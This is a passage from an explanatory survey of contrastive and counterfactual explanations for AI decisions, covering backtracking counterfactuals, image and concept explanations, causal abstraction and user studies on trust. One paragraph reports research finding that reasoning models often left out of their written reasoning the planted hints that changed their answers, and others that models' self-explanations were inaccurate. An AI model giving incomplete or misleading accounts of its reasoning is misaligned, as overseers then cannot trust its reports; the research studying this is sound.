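Some philosophers have the opposite worry, that a non-backtracking counterfactual requires a small miracle to break the laws of nature. That objection seems weak here because the "law" in the loan example is a savings habit, and a gift from a relative is enough to break it.

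Both readings can sound natural in ordinary conversation. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, imagines two people on a high roof with no net. One says, "If you were to jump, you would die." The other replies that they have no death wish, so if they were to jump, there would be a net. The first speaker holds fixed the absence of a net, while the second holds fixed their own wish to live.

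Von Kügelgen and colleagues cite psychological experiments that found the same flexibility. In a 2013 study by Gerstenberg and colleagues, most people did not backtrack when asked about the effects of a hypothetical event, but people were more likely to do so when asked about its causes. A model of these judgments by Lucas and Kemp (2015) keeps each background factor at its actual value with a fixed probability and otherwise resamples it. The philosopher Julian Reiss says historians also backtrack, because they look for a plausible way the altered event could have come about.

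Lewis's objection rules out using backtracking to test what caused what, but not using it to answer other questions. Von Kügelgen and colleagues accept this distinction. One of them, Beckers, had earlier based his own account of explanation on interventions.

### Which reading suits which question

An applicant who wants to know what to do needs the interventional reading. On the backtracking reading, a balance of 28,000 dollars goes with an approval, but only because it goes with a salary of 85,000. An applicant who took this as advice and deposited 3,000 dollars would be refused again.

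Backtracking suits the question of what we can learn from the refusal about the applicant's situation. We suppose the application was approved, and the explanation is the feature values that would most likely have accompanied the approval. Von Kügelgen and colleagues propose that "x rather than x*" explains the actual decision if x* is the most likely set of features given the other decision and the actual case.

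For the loan applicant, the answer depends heavily on the choice of closeness:

| Closeness | Most likely salary | Most likely balance | Share of the 25,000 shortfall due to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ₁ = 20,000, σ₂ = 6,000 | 82,350 | 28,530 | 74% |
| σ₁ = σ₂ | 77,000 | 29,600 | 20% |

The pay column includes the savings that come with a higher salary. One analyst would tell the applicant that the main problem was low pay, and another would say it was low savings, even though both agree on the bank's rule, the equations and the facts about the applicant.

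Von Kügelgen and colleagues also recommend backtracking for people who want to contest a decision. Whether they need it depends on the complaint, since someone whose balance was mistyped only needs the software rerun with the correct figure.

Questions about protected attributes are harder. An analyst can change a race field and see whether the software's output changes, but it is much less clear what it means to intervene on a person's race. Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024) point out in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* that social categories such as race and ethnicity are often used to define each other, so one can't neatly change one and leave the rest alone. They hold the protected attribute fixed and ask what would explain a different outcome for the person as they are.

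Bynum and colleagues give the example of an employer who makes offers to everyone in the majority group but only to minority applicants with above-average qualifications. They compare the qualifications of people with offers in each group. If qualifications follow a standard bell curve in both groups, majority applicants with offers are average, while minority applicants with offers are 0.8 standard deviations above average. This comparison reveals the double standard without requiring us to imagine an applicant changing groups.

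The comparison has to be between groups, though. For a rejected minority applicant alone, the backtracking answer is that better qualifications would have led to an offer. This is true, but it leaves out that the employer would have hired a majority applicant with the same qualifications. The comparison also relies on a measure of qualifications, which Bynum and colleagues warn may partly reflect unequal access to resources.

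### Backtracking with deep generative models

Nobody can write the equations for images by hand, so *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2023) trains a neural network for each equation in a known causal graph. The networks run in both directions, so the method can recover an image's background factors, search for the closest factors that make the hypothetical fact true, and generate a new image from them. If the model contains only an input and a classifier's output, the method reduces to a search for the nearest counterfactual, with distance measured between background factors instead of pixels.

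They tested it on handwritten digits in which thicker strokes cause higher brightness. When they asked what a digit would have looked like if it had been brighter, backtracking also made the strokes thicker, and the results resembled real examples from the dataset. The interventional method left the thickness unchanged and produced bright, thin digits unlike the training data. When they asked about thickness, which has no causes in the model, the two methods agreed. Reversing the arrow between thickness and brightness changed the backtracking answers, so the quality of those answers depends on the accuracy of the causal graph.

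In a second test, they asked how a photograph of an elderly woman would have differed if she had had a beard. Backtracking changed her gender, kept her age and made her balder, because older men are often bald in the causal model. A method without a causal model changed her gender but did not make her balder. These answers show how such features go together in the world, but not what a particular face classifier would do.

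Fatemi and colleagues worried that altered background factors can be close to the actual ones while the features end up far apart. Their method, BRACE, minimises both distances together:

> d(x, x*) + λ × d(u, u*)

If λ is zero, this is the search for the nearest counterfactual, and as λ grows it approaches the method of Kladny and colleagues. They tried it on a 24-year-old woman from the German credit data whom the decision model had classed as high-risk:

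| Method | Age | Loan | Months | Monthly payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual application | 24 | $4,308 | 48 | $90 |
| Nearest counterfactual; causal recourse | 24 | $4,308 | 32.8 | $131 |
| BRACE (λ = 1.2) | 24 | $3,736 | 33.3 | $112 |
| Deep backtracking | 27.2 | $2,727 | 35.7 | $76 |

Fatemi and colleagues argue that BRACE's answer is easier to act on because the monthly payment stays closer to the original. Deep backtracking keeps the payment even closer, but it also changes the applicant's age by adding three years. The comparison covers two applicants and involves no users. It also treats backtracking answers as advice, but they are advice only if the applicant can act to produce the same features.

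### Limiting what may vary

Full backtracking can change anything about a person's past, including things the question was meant to hold fixed. *Causality Without Causal Models* notes that one can move smoothly from allowing backtracking to forbidding it by fixing suitable variables. *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (de Aguas and Jullum, 2026) develops this idea for background factors. The analyst chooses a scope, which is the set of background factors that may differ. All other background factors keep their actual values. A separate distribution gives the probability of each change within the scope.

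In the loan example, a scope of U₁ alone gives the salary of 91,667, and a scope of U₂ alone gives 75,000. If the scope contains only factors that don't affect the balance, the balance can't reach 30,000 and the question has no answer.

De Aguas and Jullum applied the method to a standard set of US census records. They trained a program to predict whether people earned more than 50,000 dollars a year from their education, type of employer, working hours and occupation. They then took 200 people with an unfavourable prediction and generated 1,000 altered pasts for each. In the results below, "redrawn" means that the factors in the scope were drawn afresh, and "close" means that they stayed strongly correlated with the actual ones:

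| Factors allowed to vary | Favourable, redrawn | Favourable, close | More education* | Longer hours* | New occupation* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education only | 7.6% | 3.2% | 99.6% | 76.6% | 63.3% |
| All four features | 8.2% | 4.1% | 91.6% | 77.2% | 86.5% |
| Every factor in the model | 8.9% | 5.1% | 91.5% | 79.7% | 87.7% |

*Average share of the favourable redrawn cases.

Even when only the education factor could vary, most favourable cases also had longer hours and a different occupation, because these features still respond to education when their own background factors are fixed. Leaving occupation's background factor out of the scope is therefore not enough to hold someone's occupation constant.

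When the altered pasts had to stay close to the actual ones, the education-only scope produced a favourable case for only 42.5 percent of the people, and the simulation found no explanation for the rest. De Aguas and Jullum caution that the causal graph is a benchmark taken from earlier work, not an established account of what determines people's earnings.

They prove that some backtracking explanations can be restated as a policy that sets features directly. The census explanations can be restated this way because the program's decision depends only on the four features. Using the policy as advice still requires assuming that people can change all four together.

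De Aguas and Jullum also measured how much the explanations depend on the assumed link between the actual and altered cases. They asked how often people whose prediction became favourable would have had at least a bachelor's degree. Without the link, using only separate totals for the actual and altered cases, the answer could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent in 16 of 18 settings. Adding the share of people whose prediction was unfavourable in the actual case and favourable in the altered one narrowed the median range to about 12 percentage points. Ordinary records don't usually contain that share, since they cover only what happened.

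## Contrastive explanations of neural networks and language models

Like any other program, a neural network supplies its own causal model. The network consists of many small units, each of which computes a number, called its activation, from the activations of earlier units. An analyst can set any of these numbers and observe the effect on the output.

People can't think in terms of a neural network's low-level variables, such as individual pixels. Miller's insect program used five named features, such as legs and wings, whereas ResNet50, an image classifier that appears in several of the studies below, normally takes in 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels. The explanation "The output was 'bee' rather than 'fly' because pixel 20,417 was dark" could be true, but it wouldn't help anyone understand the decision. Researchers have therefore tried to build explanations from larger units, such as regions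 of an image, human concepts or patterns of activation inside the network.

### Regions of an image

Chockler and Halpern model an image classifier as an SCM with only two layers, the pixels and the output. They assume that the pixels don't affect one another. The variables are the numbers that the software receives, like the bank's input fields, so painting over one pixel doesn't change the others. The assumption therefore holds even though a tumour changes many pixels at once.

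In this model, an explanation is a minimal set of pixels that still produces the same label when all other pixels are masked, usually with black. An image can have several explanations. For example, a cat's ears and nose might be enough for the label "cat", and so might its front paws and fur.

Finding such a set exactly takes too long for real images. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, present a program called ReX that approximates one:

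1. Divide the image at random into four rectangles.
2. Mask different combinations of rectangles and run the classifier on each result.
3. Score each rectangle by how few others it needs to produce the label. A rectangle that is enough by itself scores 1, and one that needs a partner scores 1/2.
4. Divide the important rectangles again, and continue until they contain fewer than ten pixels.
5. Repeat the process from 20 random starting divisions and average the scores.
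6. Starting from a fully masked image, reveal the pixels in order of score until the label returns.

In a photograph of a partly hidden bus, the rear tyre alone was enough to classify the image as a bus, while the front tyre was enough only with a sliver of the rear one. ReX's explanations covered on average 3 to 4 percent of the image for ResNet50 and a similar network, and 14 to 22 percent for a vision transformer, which has a different design. Other methods needed more pixels in every case.

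These explanations are sufficient only against a black background. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, found a few pixels that were enough for the label "ladybug". When they revealed a few more pixels from the same photograph, the label changed to "eft", a young newt, even though the whole photograph gets the label "ladybug". (The paper puts the number of extra pixels at 10 in one place and 20 in another.)

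They therefore define a stricter "complete" explanation. Its pixels must be enough to produce the label, and masking them in the full image must also change the label. The new label then serves as the foil, so nobody has to choose one in advance. When they masked the area around a colobus monkey's muzzle, ResNet50 labelled the picture as a guenon, another kind of monkey. The masked pixels therefore help explain why the label was "colobus" rather than "guenon". Other foils were stranger. Masking changed one label from "washbasin" to "toilet seat", and changed another network's mistaken label of "ox" to "moped". Masking leaves a black patch, so the new label may partly reflect how the network reacts to black patches.

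### Medical images

Explanations of this kind can expose a classifier that is right for the wrong reason. *Causality in Explainable AI*, a post by CHAI, a British research group on causality in healthcare, describes a brain tumour classifier that correctly labelled two scans. In one, ReX highlighted roughly the area of the tumour, but in the other it highlighted the patient's eyeball, which caused the classifier's output but not the cancer. *MRxaI* (Blake, Chockler and colleagues, 2023) reports that ReX performed as well on brain scans as Grad-CAM, a standard method that needs access to the network's internals. Most of the other methods that work without such access were unsuitable for medical images.

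A classification of "no tumour" is harder to explain than one of "tumour", because a tumour could have appeared almost anywhere and no small region is responsible for its absence. Chockler and Halpern suggest explaining it as radiologists do, by pointing to the most suspicious areas and saying what would have to be different there. Their definition allows this, but methods that start by ranking pixels by importance have no obvious ranking to use here.

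In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) construct the foil instead. They start with a scan that the classifier labels healthy, find the most similar scan that it labels diseased, and look up the ReX explanation for that second scan. They then take a small rectangle of the healthy scan and shift its pixels, step by step, toward the pixel values in that explanation. If the label doesn't change, they try a larger rectangle.

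They tested the method on 560 brain scan images and 277 photographs of skin lesions. With a fairly tight limit on how different the new image could look, the best version changed the label for 85 percent of the brain images. It changed the label for 67 percent of the skin photographs, but with a looser limit on one of the two similarity measures. Two methods based on generative AI altered the images much more. They changed the label more often than the new method did on skin photographs when the limit was loose, but one of them produced images that resembled each other far more than the originals did, which suggests that it had learned only one way to change the label.

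The method copies the pixel values from the diseased scan but not their arrangement, so the altered patch may not look like a tumour. Kelly and colleagues want to audit the classifier, so it is useful for them to learn that a harmless-looking patch can change a diagnosis. The lack of resemblance would be a serious fault if the images were meant to explain the disease. They have not yet tested whether clinicians find the images helpful.

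### Human concepts

A highlighted image region shows where the evidence for a classification is, but not what about that region mattered. In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to predict whether a face looks young. Grad-CAM highlighted one man's chin and one woman's eyes, so the user has to guess what was youthful about the chin or the eyes.

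Their own explanations use concepts such as gray hair and glasses. This requires an SCM that describes how the concepts affect one another in the world, and a generator that turns a list of concept values into a photograph while keeping the rest of the original picture. To find out whether the classifier would have classified someone as old if they had gray hair, they change that concept in the SCM, update any concepts that depend on it, generate the new photograph and run the classifier. As in LEWIS, the result is the probability that the decision would have been different.

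They tried this on CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs. Among people whom the classifier labelled young, gray hair would have changed the label to "old" with probability 0.32, and glasses with probability 0.002. The probability for gray hair was 0.58 for men and 0.18 for women, a difference that might be worth investigating before using the classifier.

The SCM matters when one concept affects others. For one woman's photograph, making her old changed the label with a probability of only 0.12. The classifier still labelled her young in the generated picture where she was older but had neither gray hair nor glasses, and labelled her old in the versions with either or both. Treating the concepts as independent would have given a probability of zero.

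The results also differ from those of TCAV, an older method that measures how often a small step toward a concept raises the score for a label. A second classifier rated faces as attractive or unattractive. For women it rated unattractive, a step toward arched eyebrows raised the score 99.5 percent of the time. But giving arched eyebrows to the young women in this group changed the rating with a probability of only 0.034. A rise in the score often isn't enough to change the decision, and TCAV may also pick up other features that tend to accompany arched eyebrows.

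The generator is the weak point. Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge that its pictures of people with gray hair were relatively poor, which may have affected the classifier. The 0.32 therefore reflects both the classifier and the generator. The SCM is also uncertain, because a language model chose the direction of many of its arrows.

### Checking concept explanations against known answers

Such explanations are hard to check because nobody has a second photograph of the same person at the same moment with gray hair. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by writing the SCM that generates the data. In one example, gender affects a job applicant's education and work experience. GPT-4o then writes each applicant's personal statement from the values of these variables, a template and some invented personal details.

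To create a counterfactual, they change one concept, recalculate the concepts that depend on it, and have GPT-4o write the statement again with the same template and personal details. This follows Pearl's three-step procedure, with the template and details among the background factors. They run the model they want to explain on both texts, and the difference in its predictions is, by construction, the true effect of the change. Each explanation method must estimate that effect without access to the second text.

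The benchmark also includes interviews with nurses about the risk of violence at work and posts from people describing their symptoms. Toker and colleagues tested explanations of five models, from small classifiers to GPT-4o. One of their measures is how often a method correctly judges which of two changes has the larger effect. A perfect score is 1, and guessing would score about 0.5:

| Method | Average score |
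|---|---|
| Find a similar text with the changed concept, using a model trained on the task | 0.74 |
| Find a text with matching concepts | 0.69 |
| Ask a language model to edit the text | 0.49 |
| Erase the concept from the model's internal representation (symptom posts only) | 0.46 |

The score for edited texts is surprising because this method beat matching on an earlier benchmark of restaurant reviews. People wrote that benchmark's counterfactuals by editing the original reviews, and Toker and colleagues suggest that language models imitate human edits well. In the new benchmark, the correct counterfactual is what the SCM and GPT-4o would have produced.

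Under that standard, changing an applicant's gender can also change their education, so the "effect of gender" on the model's decision includes the effect of a different education. This is like asking what a real raise would do, rather than what typing a new number into the salary field would do. Someone who suspects that the word "she" affects a model's decision needs to ask what happens when only that word changes.

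Toker and colleagues also conclude that GPT-4o responds unusually little to demographic concepts, probably because of its safety training. Their figures only partly support this. GPT-4o responded less than the three models trained on the data to changes in an applicant's race, gender or age, but in the nurse interviews it responded more strongly to race than any other model did.

### Swapping internal states

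Explanations in terms of pixels or concepts describe a network's inputs, so they can't distinguish the one-stage bank from the two-stage bank. To tell them apart, an analyst has to look at the steps between input and output. Causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2021, tests whether a simple causal model correctly describes those steps.

Suppose a network refuses anyone with a low income or high debts, and an analyst suspects that it works like the two-stage bank, where F = 1 means that the income filter rejected the applicant and S = 1 means that the second stage did. The analyst proposes that a certain activation represents S, and picks two applicants:

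| | Income | Debts | F | S | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Good | High | 0 | 1 | Refused |
| Ben | Low | High | 1 | 0 | Refused |

The analyst runs the network on Ben and records the activation, then runs it on Anna with Ben's activation in place of hers. If the two-stage model is right, F and S are now both 0, and the network should approve the loan even though it refused both applicants. In a network that works like the one-stage bank, the closest equivalent would be an activation that represents high debts. Anna and Ben both have high debts, so the network would still refuse after the swap. Researchers repeat the test on many pairs of inputs and report how often the output matches the simple model's prediction.

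Networks often spread a variable over many activations, so the analyst also needs a map between the activations and the simple model's variables. Most researchers use linear maps, which can do little more than rotate and combine activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the maps need not be linear, any network can be matched to any algorithm under fairly mild assumptions.

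In the bank example, the activations of a one-stage network still contain information about both income and debts. A flexible enough map could extract both, calculate S itself, and translate "S = 0" into whatever activations make the network approve the loan. The network would then pass the test for a second stage it doesn't have. In one experiment, Sutter and colleagues got perfect scores on this kind of test from language models with random weights, even though the models couldn't do the task, which was to complete sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to".

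Allowing only linear maps makes the test harder to pass, but a network could then fail because it stores the variable nonlinearly. The result of a swap therefore depends on an assumption about how networks store information, and the test can't confirm that assumption.

### The part of a representation that separates fact from foil

None of the methods so far lets the user name a foil and see which internal information favoured the fact over it. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, do this for text classifiers, using the fact that the last step of a typical classifier is simple. The network turns the text into a list of numbers, h, and each label has its own list of weights, w. The label's score is the weighted sum w · h, and the label with the highest score wins. The choice between fact and foil therefore depends on a single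 quantity:

> u · h, where u = w_fact − w_foil

If it is positive, the fact beats the foil. Jacovi and colleagues keep only the part of h that lies in the direction of u:

> C(h) = ((u · h) / (u · u)) × u

The rest of h supports both labels equally, so they discard it.

Imagine an insect classifier in which h consists of three numbers that stand for six legs, a stinger and four wings:

| | Six legs | Stinger | Four wings |
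|---|---|---|---|
| Weights for "bee" | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Weights for "fly" | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Weights for "spider" | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| u for bee rather than fly | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| u for bee rather than spider | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The legs drop out when the foil is a fly and come back when it is a spider, as Lipton's Difference Condition requires.

The numbers in a real network don't come with labels, so Jacovi and colleagues remove a feature from the representation, or mask words in the text, and measure how the choice changes. Their measure considers only the probabilities of the fact and the foil:

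> [p(fact) / (p(fact) + p(foil))] before − [the same ratio] after

One study applied a contrastive method to a model that reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Such models often rely on word overlap, answering "implies" when all the main words of the second sentence also appear in the first. Removing information about this overlap reduced the share for "implies" by 0.433 when the foil (the answer it was compared with) was "neutral", but by only 0.006 when the foil was "contradicts". Overlap therefore helps explain why the model chose "implies" over "neutral", but not over "contradicts".

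The removal erases only information that a linear formula could detect. If the output doesn't change, that shows at most that the final layer didn't use the feature, since earlier layers may already have used it.

Later researchers extended the idea from classifiers to language models, which choose among tens of thousands of possible next words or word fragments. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) looked for the input words that led a model to predict one word instead of another. Their explanations matched known rules of grammar better than explanations without a foil did. Researchers who study the inner workings of language models also often measure the difference between two words' scores, which equals u · h. They often swap activations to find which parts of the network produce this difference.

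### What language models say about their own decisions

The easiest way to get a contrastive explanation from a chatbot is to ask it what would have changed its answer. The reply is only more generated text and may be wrong, but anyone can test it by making that change to the prompt and asking again.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, ran this test on ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, all released in 2024. Each model first classified a text, then edited it as little as possible so that its own answer would change, and finally classified the edited version. The texts were film reviews, which the models labelled positive or negative, and pairs of sentences, for which they decided whether one implied the other. This is how often the answer really changed, averaged over three ways of wording the request:

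| Task | Family | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Llama 3 | 4% | 89% |
| Film reviews | Qwen 2.5 | 12% | 87% |
| Sentence pairs | Llama 3 | 20% | 88% |
| Sentence pairs | Qwen 2.5 | 51% | 94% |

Each doubling in model size went with an increase of about 12 percentage points. Kalyvas and colleagues take this to mean that larger models are better at identifying the evidence behind their own decisions. A simpler interpretation is possible, at least for the film reviews. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" would change almost any competent classifier's answer, so a model could succeed using general knowledge of reviews, without any information about its own decisions. Checking whether a model's edits change its own answers more often than they change other models' answers would help separate the two interpretations.

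In one version of the test, the models first listed the words that had caused their answer and then changed only those. Their edits were usually smaller and overlapped more with the words that human annotators had marked as relevant. Kalyvas and colleagues say that this made the explanations less faithful, but their results are mixed. The average success rate was 63 percent, compared with 62 percent for the plain request and 65 percent when the model could see its earlier answer in the same conversation. The largest Qwen model's success rate on film reviews did fall, from 94 to 83 percent. Explanations that looked more reasonable to people were not reliably more accurate.

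A high success rate is also little evidence that the edits were as small as possible. A model that rewrote the entire review would nearly always succeed, but its edit would explain almost nothing. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found that when models were asked for a counterfactual, their edits usually changed their answers but were much larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest possible edit, the models tended to make edits too small to change the answer.

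Models can also leave out what made the difference. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. The researchers could detect these omissions because they had planted the hints. An ordinary user can test the changes that a model suggests, but this won't reveal a cause that the model never mentions.

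## What experiments show about people's understanding and trust

Researchers have seldom run experiments on whether a correct explanation helps the person who receives it. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, cite a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, of which only 21 percent included any test on users.

The existing studies measure four outcomes. A refused loan applicant, for example, might find the explanation satisfying, learn to predict what the software would do with other applications, make better decisions, or trust the software as much as its record justifies. An explanation can improve one of these without improving the others.

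### Game-playing agents explained through an SCM

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) built contrastive explanations from an SCM and tested them on 120 people. The explanations were about a program that had learned by trial and error to play a simplified StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies and attack each other.

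The researchers drew the causal graph by hand. It linked nine variables, including the numbers of workers, supply depots, barracks and destroyed enemy buildings, and each arrow corresponded to one of the program's four actions. They then estimated the equations from records of the program's training games.

Suppose a user asks why the program built a supply depot rather than barracks. The method works out the conditions under which barracks would have been the better choice and compares them with the actual ones. In the paper's example, the program had one depot, and barracks would have been better if it had three. Only the number of depots differs, so the answer mentions only the depots and the goal they serve, as Lipton's Difference Condition requires. The sentence shown to users left out the numbers and said only that building a depot was more desirable, in order to have more depots and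 ultimately destroy more enemy units and buildings.

These equations describe how actions change the game, not how the program chooses an action. The explanations therefore assume that the program does whatever its goals most require. To check this assumption, Madumal and colleagues used the equations to predict the program's next action. The predictions were right about 95 percent of the time in StarCraft II, but only 57 percent for a simulated walking robot.

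In the experiment, participants watched five short clips and could ask "why?" and "why not?" questions about each. They then watched eight new clips and predicted the program's next action, scoring two points for a correct answer, one for "I don't know" and none for a wrong answer. Each group had 30 people:

| What participants received | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal explanations | 10.90 |
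| Causal explanations with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Statements of which variables an action would increase | 8.97 |
| Video only | 8.53 |

Someone who always answered "I don't know" would have scored 8. The simpler causal explanations beat the video by 2.4 points (p = 0.006), or just over one extra correct prediction, and beat the statements about variables by 2.0 points (p = 0.034). The detailed causal explanations were not significantly better than the video or the statements.

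Participants also rated the simpler causal explanations as more satisfying, complete and detailed than the statements about variables, by 0.7 to 1.0 points on five-point scales. They didn't report significantly better understanding, even though their predictions were better.

Trust didn't differ significantly between the groups. Madumal and colleagues had expected trust to rise with understanding. They suggest that people may need more time with the program, or that it was "simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player", in which case understanding it better would give people no reason to trust it more.

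The study is good evidence that this package of explanations helped people predict the program. It doesn't show which part helped, because the causal groups received "why" answers, "why not" answers and a diagram of the causal chain together, and no group received contrastive answers that weren't based on a causal model.

### Counterfactual and causal wording

The psychologist Ruth Byrne and her colleagues compared explanations that differ mainly in wording. In their experiments, a "causal explanation" is a sentence that uses "because" and need not come from a causal model.

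Warren and colleagues told 127 people about an app that judges whether somebody is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Participants guessed the app's answer in 40 cases and saw the correct answer after each guess. One group also learned, for example, that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk three units instead of four. Another learned that he was over the limit because he drank four units, and a control group learned only that he was over it. All three groups then judged 40 new cases without feedback. These are the results, with accuracy averaged over both phases:

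| | Counterfactual | Causal | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 63.6% | 61.4% | 59.0% |
| Satisfaction (sum of ratings) | 27.8 | 22.8 | 25.9 |
| Trust (sum of ratings) | 26.2 | 20.2 | 23.1 |

People who saw counterfactual explanations made significantly better predictions than the control group, which saw no explanations, but not significantly better ones than people who saw causal explanations. The paper reports an effect size of d = 0.22 (0.22 standard deviations) for the first comparison, but its printed means and standard deviations imply about 0.6. The gap between the counterfactual and causal groups was much larger for satisfaction (d = 0.76) and trust (d = 0.88), both of which were higher with counterfactuals. Neither group differed significantly from the control group on these measures, so the gap may be due as much to people disliking the causal explanations as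 to their liking the counterfactual ones.

All three groups used the same app, which made the same decisions, so the difference in trust can't reflect a difference in reliability. Surprisingly, the counterfactual group didn't predict significantly better than the causal group, even though the counterfactual explanations also gave a value that would have changed the answer.

People predicted decisions better when they depended on a feature with two values, such as a full or empty stomach, than on one with many values, such as weight. Their accuracy improved between the phases only for two-valued features, whichever type of explanation they received. Salary and bank balance have many values, so people may also find loan decisions harder to predict from explanations.

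*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) describes a study by Wang and Yin in which counterfactuals improved people's predictions without reliably raising their confidence.

Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, ran four experiments with a total of 720 people. Half used the alcohol app, and the others used an invented app that judged whether chemicals were safe to handle. The cases and their logic were the same, but details such as units of alcohol were replaced with ones such as pH, so that everyday knowledge didn't help. Participants rated the helpfulness of 16 explanations and then judged 16 new cases.

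In the first experiment, participants predicted an app's decisions. They rated counterfactual explanations as more helpful than causal ones (partial η² = 0.11, a medium to large effect), but their predictions were equally accurate with both.

In the second, they had to say whether they would drive or handle the chemical themselves. Their decisions agreed with the app more often after counterfactual explanations, but the effect was small (partial η² = 0.03). Counterfactuals did better in eight of the 16 cases and worse in six. They helped when the app's answer was "safe", while causal explanations helped when it was "unsafe". In both situations, the more useful explanation mentioned the danger, as in "would have been over the limit if" or "was over the limit because". The advantage of counterfactuals may therefore come from mentioning the danger rather than from their form.

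In the last two experiments, Celar and Byrne reversed all the app's decisions and explanations. This is how often participants' judgments agreed with the app, where guessing would give 50 percent:

| | Alcohol | Chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| Normal app, predicting its decision | 66% | 56% |
| Normal app, making one's own decision | 63% | 57% |
| Reversed app, predicting its decision | 42% | 52% |
| Reversed app, making one's own decision | 43% | 53% |

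People who used the reversed alcohol app relied on what they already knew. They also rated its explanations much less helpful than users of the reversed chemical app rated theirs. Anyone who knows a little about alcohol can see that an empty stomach doesn't keep a drinker under the limit, but few people could spot a similar error about an unfamiliar chemical rating. Agreement with the reversed apps did not differ significantly between counterfactual and causal explanations.

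An app that is always wrong is easier to detect than one that is occasionally wrong, so these results provide little evidence about how people would cope with ordinary errors.

### Learning from an AI's advice

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested whether explanations help people make better decisions after they stop using the AI. The 628 participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people, such as a 62-year-old who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 71 percent of the time.

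The researchers trained a simple model on earlier participants' choices to predict what people would get wrong, and used its most likely incorrect answer as the foil. For Natalie, the foil was resistance training, while the AI recommended pilates. A second model, trained on an expert's choices, scored both exercises on each relevant feature and subtracted one set of scores from the other. GPT-4 turned the differences into a written explanation that resistance training might build more muscle but pilates would do more for flexibility. A one-sided explanation instead listed everything in favour of pilates.

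Participants answered five questions alone, then 14 with help, then five more alone. The scores below take account of how well they did at the start:

| Group | Correct afterwards, without AI | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| One-sided explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrastive, predicted foil | 47% | 58% |
| Contrastive, random foil | 41% | 54% |
| Contrastive, participant's own first choice as foil | 43% | 59% |

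Contrastive explanations with a predicted foil taught people more than one-sided explanations did, by about 0.4 of a question out of five (d = 0.35, 95 percent confidence interval 0.11 to 0.60). Their advantage over contrastive explanations with a random foil was smaller and not quite significant (d = 0.26, p = 0.09), so there is only suggestive evidence that the choice of foil matters. Explanations that used the participant's own first choice as the foil didn't teach significantly more than one-sided ones, which is surprising because that choice is the most accurate foil available. People in that group also felt less competent and less free in their choices, perhaps because the AI kept correcting them.

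The explanations didn't improve decisions made with the AI's help. Participants were right 56 percent of the time with predicted foils and 58 percent with one-sided explanations, compared with 31 percent for people without AI. Someone who copied every recommendation would have been right 71 percent of the time. Participants often rejected correct recommendations and accepted incorrect ones.

On the questions where the AI was wrong, people with AI support got 14 percent right, while people without it got 29 percent. The design may have made these errors hard to catch, because whenever the AI recommended a wrong exercise, the explanation compared it with a predicted foil that was also wrong. The experiment didn't test cases where the AI was wrong and the foil was correct, in which the comparison might alert someone to the mistake.

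People's feelings about their progress were a poor guide to it, since how much they learned had no correlation with how competent they felt.

The form of a counterfactual may also matter. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) asked 236 people to estimate Dutch house prices with an AI's help. Some saw a single counterfactual house that the AI would have valued at 50,000 less, while others saw a range of values for each feature. Other groups saw scores for how much each feature contributed, or no explanation.

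People who saw ranges made significantly better estimates than those without an explanation, but people who saw single counterfactuals did not. The standardised effects were similar, at 0.16 for ranges and 0.12 for single counterfactuals, and the explanation types didn't differ significantly. The paper's claim that ranges are clearly better is therefore too strong. No kind of explanation made people significantly better at predicting AI estimates they couldn't see.

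### Trust that matches reliability

Röber and colleagues also let participants choose between their own estimate and the AI's. People who had seen ranges chose the AI more often than the control group, but only when they knew all ten features of the house. Relying on the AI was usually sensible, because people's own estimates tended to be further off. But the AI's accuracy stayed the same, so the experiment couldn't test whether people would have trusted a worse AI less.

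Testing whether people trust an AI appropriately requires comparing their behaviour when it is right with their behaviour when it is wrong. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier study of a simulated app that recommended insulin doses. Rule-based contrastive explanations made people feel they understood the app better, but didn't help them predict its advice more accurately, and people tended to follow the advice even when it was wrong.

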